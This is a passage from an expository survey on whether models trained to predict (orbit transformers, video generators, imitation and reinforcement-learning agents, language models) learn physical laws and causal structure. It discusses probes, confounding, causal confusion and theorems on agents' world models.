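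The obvious solution is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a model predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. These errors can send the predicted planet into the sun or out of the system. They added random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the model to cope with slightly wrong inputs. Plain numbers then gave more accurate orbits than bins.

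Better prediction still didn't produce a precise representation of force. That required limiting how much of the past the model could see. If two observations are close together in time, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Without the acceleration term, the planet would continue in a straight line at a constant speed. A model given only the last two positions can calculate every term except the acceleration, so it has to learn how gravity depends on position. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

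Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test which of these their transformers did:

| Positions the model could see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The models had the same training objective, but those given only two positions represented forces almost perfectly, while those given 100 represented ellipses. The models given more positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing one that fitted ellipses.

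On the training data, a model that continues ellipses is at no disadvantage to one that calculates forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet was pulled only by its star and its orbit was an ellipse. In half of their sequences they recorded positions only every six months, by which time the Earth has gone halfway around the Sun and the approximation above is useless. Training on such data rewards fitting ellipses. The difference between the models would matter if, for example, another star passed close by, because a model that calculates forces could add that star's pull, while one that continues ellipses could not account for it.

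Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would handle such cases better. Their simulations gave every star the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, which made the problem easier than the original one. They also chose a limit of two positions because they already knew Newton's laws, and someone trying to discover an unknown law wouldn't know what limit to choose.

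Even so, the experiment helps explain the original failure. Training a model to predict doesn't determine whether it learns the underlying rule, because several solutions can predict the training data equally well. The form of the input, the amount of history and the range of the data all affect which solution the model finds.

### Moving balls on video

An earlier experiment found similar shortcuts in models that predict video. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models from scratch on simple simulations, such as a ball moving at a constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling after a sideways throw. Given three frames, the models generated the rest.

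For a ball at constant speed, the best-trained model had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. The measurement introduced an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. As the number of training videos rose from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million, a medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

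The errors suggest that the models were imitating the most similar training video. In one test, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls moving left or right. When they showed it a slow ball moving right, it sometimes predicted that the ball would turn around and go left. In another, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. The model turned a blue ball into a blue square within moments, and it made this kind of substitution in all 1,400 tests. The researchers compared pairs of features in this way and found that the models matched videos by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

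The models did much better when a test combined familiar things in a new way. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics:

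| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Each combination had 100,000 videos, so training on more combinations also meant more videos. But the models were already very good at familiar combinations with the smallest dataset, so variety is the more likely reason for the improvement. The models could also handle unseen speeds that fell in a small gap between speeds they had seen. A varied enough dataset can therefore make many new situations resemble familiar ones, which is useful in practice even if the model never learns a general law.

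### Newer tests of video models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that larger models have many of the same weaknesses. The earlier models were tiny by current standards and learned only from cartoon-like scenes, so their failures alone might not apply to large models trained on real video.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten video models on everyday scenes, such as a sliding book that knocks over a can. Each model received an image and a text prompt that stated the gravity, friction or starting speed. The researchers then ran a physics simulator with many values to find the one that best matched the motion in the generated video.

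The motion was almost unrelated to the gravity in the prompt. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 across the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos put through the same procedure. When prompted for the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s², the model that did best on gravity, MiniMax-H3, produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², slightly more than on Earth.

A model could do badly on this test even if it predicts falling objects well, because ordinary video captions don't state the strength of gravity and it may not have learned what "1.62 m/s²" means. Li and colleagues also used a measure that depends less on exact numbers, with pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the result. For example, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slow one doesn't. The best model got both scenes right in 42% of pairs, and most models did so in less than 21%,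 even though many of the prompts described what should happen. Without such descriptions, no model got more than 12% of the pairs right.

A video can also show the right result with the wrong physics. Researchers measured both the event and gravity in 2,385 cases, and 929 of these showed the correct event but a large error in gravity. Judging a model by whether its videos look right can be even more misleading. A still video made by repeating the first frame was closer, pixel by pixel, to the true video than any of the ten models' outputs.

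*Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when a scene involves several physical laws in turn, as when the result of a fall determines what happens in a collision. They also do worse on real scenes, which look less familiar, than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

Training on better data helps. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on simulated videos that deliberately varied gravity, friction and speed, then tested it on four types of interaction left out of the training. Its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. The new interactions used familiar objects and ranges of gravity and speed, so the test measured how well the model could recombine what it had seen. More varied training data also improved recombination in the earlier study. However, smaller errors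 in gravity and speed didn't always make the predicted events more accurate. With detailed prompts, one version of the model became worse at getting both scenes in a pair right.

Another approach is to add Newton's laws to the training objective. In *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on simulated motion did much worse with higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than it had seen in training, and its error in acceleration nearly doubled. Further training with rewards based on Newton's laws reduced its errors in these conditions. Because the researchers supplied the laws, this improvement doesn't show that a model can discover them by predicting video.

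### Physics inside video models

Like the orbit model, video models may contain more physics than their output shows. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to three video models to tell possible videos from impossible ones, in which, for example, an object vanishes or changes shape. Probes on the best model's internal activity were 81% accurate on average. Probes on the compressed video that the models receive as input did no better than chance, so the models must have computed the relevant information themselves. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about physical quantities such as those that describe an object's motion.

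Esmati and colleagues could also read a thrown ball's starting position and speed from the models' activity on videos from Kang and colleagues' simulator. But these quantities are visible in the video, so a model can represent them without learning how gravity changes the ball's path. Noticing that an object has vanished doesn't require knowing a law of motion either. Esmati and colleagues caution that their probes don't show that the models represent physical laws.

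Esmati and colleagues also compare the three video models with V-JEPA 2, which is more relevant to the value of prediction. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the content of hidden parts of a video, whereas the three video models learn to remove noise from a video that is partly visible throughout. If hiding the outcome were especially important for learning physics, we would expect V-JEPA 2 to do better. But probes on the version of V-JEPA 2 that they highlight reached 71%, ten points below the best video model. This is only weak evidence against a special benefit from hiding the outcome, because the models also differ in size, design and training data.

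*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to estimate how plausible a video is while it is still mostly noise, then steers the model towards more plausible motion. This improved the videos without further training, so the model already contained useful information about physics that it did not fully use on its own.

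## When prediction teaches cause and effect

The models of planets and moving balls were trained on recordings of systems that nobody disturbed. Such recordings can be enough for near-perfect predictions without showing what would happen if someone interfered. An agent that predicts the results of its own actions has better data for learning cause and effect, but only under certain conditions.

### Why a perfect predictor can be wrong about causes

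A barometer measures air pressure, which often falls before a storm. Suppose someone writes down the reading and the weather for 100 days:

| Reading | Storm follows | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Storms follow 80% of low barometer readings and 5% of normal ones. A model given only the reading can do no better than predict those probabilities. If a child starts pushing the needle down every morning, the air pressure doesn't change, so storms still come on 20% of days. But the model now gets a low reading every day and predicts an 80% chance of a storm, four times the actual rate.

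The usual notation uses "do" to mark an intervention. P(storm | low) is the chance of a storm when we observe a low reading, which is 0.8 here. P(storm | do(low)) is the chance of a storm when someone forces the reading to be low, which is 0.2 here.

We know that barometers don't cause storms, but a model that has only the records doesn't. More records won't always help. Take two machines, X and Y, that are on or off together most of the time:

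| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 40% | 10% |
| X off | 10% | 40% |

One explanation is that X turns on at random half the time and Y copies it with 80% reliability. Another is that Y turns on at random and X copies Y. Both produce exactly this table, so a model that has learned the table perfectly has no reason to prefer either. But they disagree about what happens when someone flips a switch by hand:

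| Intervention | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Turn X on | Y is on 80% of the time | Y is on 50% of the time |
| Turn Y on | X is on 50% of the time | X is on 80% of the time |

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that choose between two actions. Any agent that learns only from recordings must choose badly in at least one of the environments Yu constructs, even with unlimited data. An agent that sees the result of one well-chosen experiment can choose perfectly in all of them.

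### When predicting the next state shows what an action does

An agent needs to know when the ordinary next-state prediction, P(next state | history, action), equals P(next state | history, do(action)). Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that the two are equal if whoever chose the recorded actions relied only on chance and information in the model's input, and if the recordings include the action in question, taken in similar circumstances.

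The model doesn't need to see everything that affects the result. Imagine a robot pushing boxes, half of them light and half heavy, that all look the same:

| Push | Light box moves | Heavy box moves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 40 cm | 10 cm | 25 cm |
| Hard | 80 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |

If the robot chooses its pushes at random, a model trained on the recordings will predict 25 cm for a gentle push and 50 cm for a hard one. These predictions don't account for each box's weight, but they give the correct average effect of pushing harder. If a human operator instead lifts each box first, then pushes the light ones gently and the heavy ones hard, gentle pushes will move boxes 40 cm and hard pushes 20 cm. A model trained on these recordings will predict the operator's results perfectly, but its predictions will wrongly imply that pushing harder moves a box less. Weight is a confounder,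 meaning that it affects both the choice of action and the result.

Some of the data in the agent experiments avoids this problem. The random alternative actions in Early Experience can't depend on anything hidden from the model. A text agent also chooses its actions based on its prompt, so a model that predicts from the same prompt has all the information behind the choice. The problem can return if the prediction model gets less information than the agent had. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that models which leave out some of the agent's observations can be confounded by them and lead to bad plans.

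A model can also fail to learn the effects of actions if the actions in its training data vary too little. If an expert driver always brakes at red lights, every recording of a red light ends with a stationary car. A model can predict these recordings perfectly without using the pedal inputs, so it may predict that the car will stop even if the driver accelerates. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this as action prediction degenerating into behaviour prediction, because the model learns what usually happens around the expert and ignores the action it is given.

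An agent's own habits can have the same effect. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must fetch a key before going to a door. Once the agent has learned to do this reliably, it always arrives with the key, so it can predict its reward from its position alone. If someone then places the agent at the door without the key, that prediction may fail. An agent therefore needs to keep trying different actions to learn what each one does.

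Even with ideal data, next-state prediction gives only the average effect of each action. Suppose a robot can move half of the objects it encounters by pushing and half by grasping. Both methods might work on the same objects, so switching between them would never change the outcome. Or grasping might work exactly where pushing fails, so switching would always change it. As Yang and colleagues point out, recordings that show one action per situation fit both cases equally well. Distinguishing them requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same situation if the agent had acted differently.

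### Demonstrations and news

Expert demonstrations often fail the first condition, because experts know things that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert's choices, with no record of where the prize was, learns that opening either box always leads to a prize. That is correct when the expert chooses, but if the model chooses a box itself, it will still predict a prize with certainty when its real chance is one half. The paper shows that the error disappears if the model can observe where the prize is, because the choice then adds no information about the prize's location.

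In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest that language models can make this kind of mistake when they write. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the name with more confidence. More of the same training text won't solve the problem, because the model is already predicting that text correctly.

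They also describe a related failure in a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. When people play at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart, because few players choose three diamonds. A model trained on these games and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although that is the best opening.

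Training the model on its own games fixes this. Under the paper's formula, the chance that the model opens with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5 as it repeatedly retrains on its games and plays like a winner. After an opening diamond, it always chooses two more, so it learns from its own games how good that opening is. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes both kinds of error in the limit. This supports a narrow version of the claim about predicting first, in which a model can correct false beliefs about its actions by acting and learning from the results.

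Imitators can also go wrong when they are given too much information. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the light may learn to brake only when the light is on, and fail to brake for a pedestrian. It still predicts the recorded driver's braking well because the light and the braking nearly always occur together.

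The researchers found the same pattern when they added the player's previous action to the screen in the video game Pong. The model then predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in which a model that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but had about twice as many collisions, although the number varied widely. To fix this, they trained a policy that could use different subsets of the inputs, then found the subset that worked best by letting the policy act or by asking the expert what to do.

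These problems matter for robots that learn to predict video from demonstrations. Yu considers policies that first predict the future and then infer an action that fits it. With unlimited demonstrations and perfect training, such a policy would choose each action exactly as often as a policy that imitates the demonstrator directly. Predicting the demonstrator's future adds no information about actions the demonstrator didn't take. Any advantage in practice must therefore have another source, such as extra video or more efficient learning from limited data.

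Forecasting world events is even further from intervention, because a model trained on OpenForesight's questions changes nothing in the world it predicts. For example, central banks often cut interest rates when they expect a recession, so a good forecaster may raise its estimated probability of a recession after a cut. An adviser who concluded that rate cuts cause recessions would be making the barometer mistake. Forecasts of experiments are an exception. If researchers give a drug to randomly chosen patients, predicting the result means predicting what the drug does. But most political and economic events are not experiments, so accurate forecasts of them are weak evidence that a model can judge the effects of a decision.

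### Two theorems about capable agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes decisions with low regret after a sufficiently wide range of changes in conditions, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is the gap between the agent's average result and the best possible average result. Lower regret implies a more accurate model.

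For example, suppose an agent can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if machine Y is on. It can't see Y, but it knows that someone has turned machine X on. The bet is worth 80 cents if X controls Y, so the agent should take it, but only 50 cents if Y controls X, so the agent should refuse. An agent that always chooses well must in effect know which machine controls the other.

The agent's choices also reveal probabilities. If someone forces X on with probability q and off otherwise, and X causes Y, the chance that Y is on is 0.2 + 0.6q. The agent should start taking the bet when q passes 2/3. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like this one to reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions.

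The conditions are demanding. The agent must do well after any variable in the environment is changed in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as being set to a fixed value, and after random mixtures of such changes. It is told which change has occurred. The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the environment, such as making a diagnosis, though the researchers expect it to extend to other decisions. It holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes a few finely balanced cases.

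Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Each goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. If the agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, its choices are enough to recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

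√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points when n is 50, and about 3 points when n is 500. The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so a series of these choices reveals the probabilities. The researchers tried a version of this on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

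This proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to agents that observe only part of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues also show that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

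To reach new goals in a familiar environment, the agent needs to know what its actions lead to, but not necessarily which of two simultaneous events causes the other. If the environment itself changes, it needs to know both. Doing well in new environments is therefore harder, and it is the case most relevant to the claim that prediction helps with new situations.

Both theorems show that an agent that generalises well must contain a model, but not that training an agent to predict will make it generalise. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that training will produce one, and that learning one is impossible if the training data fits several causal explanations. The orbit model is consistent with both theorems, because it predicted familiar orbits almost perfectly but never showed the broad competence that the theorems assume. Richens, Abel and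 colleagues count an accurate next-state predictor as a world model, but they don't prove that an agent will use such a model to act well.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) gives a more limited result in the other direction. It compares learning directly from data how good each action is with first learning to predict what actions do. It proves that, in deterministic environments, learning to predict first rules out at least as many wrong answers, and sometimes more. The advantage disappears if the predictor treats every combination of state and action as unrelated to the others, because it then can't apply what it learned about one combination to another.

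Researchers used small mazes to test whether learning to predict the results of moves helps a network handle new situations. The training data showed every possible move in mazes with one wall, but only the moves along the correct path in mazes with two walls. A network that learned directly from the data often chose the wrong move in the two-wall mazes. Networks that practised on moves imagined by a learned prediction model usually chose correctly, because the prediction model had learned that a wall blocks movement wherever it stands. This is good evidence that prediction can help an agent in a new situation when the rule is simple and the data shows what each action does. But all the networks failed when the data contained nothing from the two-wall mazes.

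### Learning to experiment from recordings

A model that never acts during training can still learn how to find out what causes what. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network on recordings of an expert who ran experiments. Each recording involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed, then chose the best variable to change to reach a given goal, such as making E as large as possible. The network learned only to predict the expert's next action.

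In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The network discovered the link through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. Follow-up tests showed that the network had to intervene at test time rather than only observe.

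Another version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each recording, and a cue showed which five. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen an expert test that combination.

Lampinen and colleagues' recordings were well suited to teaching a network how to discover causes, because their expert learned how each system worked through the recorded experiments. The recordings therefore included the evidence behind each decision. Ortega and colleagues' expert, by contrast, knew where the prize was before the recording began. Lampinen and colleagues' result shows that a model can learn a method for discovering causes by imitating someone who uses it. It doesn't show that predicting outcomes is especially useful, because their network learned to predict actions instead.

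In a harder task, the network saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and had to experiment to find out which of these features earned a reward. It learned poorly unless it also practised predicting written explanations of each result. In a related test, the rewarded object in training was unusual in all three features, so networks couldn't tell from the rewards alone which one mattered. Networks that had practised predicting explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had practised with explanations about texture chose by texture.

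The researchers also tried a text version on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on next-token prediction. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three features mattered. The model could discover that the third feature mattered in a new problem, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

All of these systems were small, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues also don't claim that watching is as good as acting, and some evidence from people suggests that it isn't. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults who could choose their own tests did well at finding rules in which several causes had to be present together. Adults in earlier studies had struggled with such rules when they could only watch.

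### Pattern completion and causal understanding

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn associations but not the effects of actions. He is right about the barometer records, but text and recordings can also describe interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment still show the effects of an intervention when someone reads about them later.

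In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested Pearl's argument with an invented language. They generated text about 59,049 small causal systems, each with four variables. Some strings described what happened when a variable was set to a certain value, and others contained a worked answer to a counterfactual question. They trained a transformer to predict the next token in both kinds of string, but for 1,000 of the systems it saw only the first kind.

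The network could still answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems. Its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. The researchers also found a record of each system's causal links in the network's internal activity. In one example, they altered a link in that record, and the network's answers changed correctly to match the altered system. The network had evidently combined what it learned about each system with a general method for answering counterfactual questions. But its training data showed that method applied to the other 58,049 systems, all of which followed the same simple kind of rule.

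*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a similar result in networks with only 4,051 weights. The networks learned to recognise the role of a shared cause and could apply this in a context where some of the relevant examples were left out of training.

Learning to predict doesn't always teach a model cause and effect. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) trained transformers on the values of linked variables. Each value depended on its causes, but its sign sometimes flipped at random, for example in 10% of cases. If an effect of that value appeared earlier in the text, the model could use it to tell whether the sign had flipped. Using effects this way improved its predictions of the training data but made it worse at working out what the causes alone implied. A second model, trained not to rely on effects, was better at this despite a higher training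 loss.

This is a subtle form of leakage, because the model can infer the outcome from its consequences. The experiment supports keeping both the outcome and its consequences out of the input. But Arpit finds that putting causes before effects isn't enough, because the model still relies on earlier values that aren't direct causes. He addresses this by training on altered copies of the text in which only the direct causes remain reliable predictors.

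Researchers can also overestimate how much causal knowledge a model has. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) started with early results suggesting that a network trained to predict the next step in a series had learned which variables influence which. The effect was highly statistically significant, but most of it disappeared when they added controls, including comparisons with models of the same size.

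Learning to complete patterns can also teach a model about cause and effect. If its training text describes both barometers that fall on their own and barometers that people have tampered with, the model has to give a storm a probability of 80% in the first case and 20% in the second to keep its loss low. To do that, it must distinguish seeing a barometer fall from making it fall. Whether it would make the same distinction for an instrument it has never read about depends on whether it has learned a general rule or just a fact about barometers.
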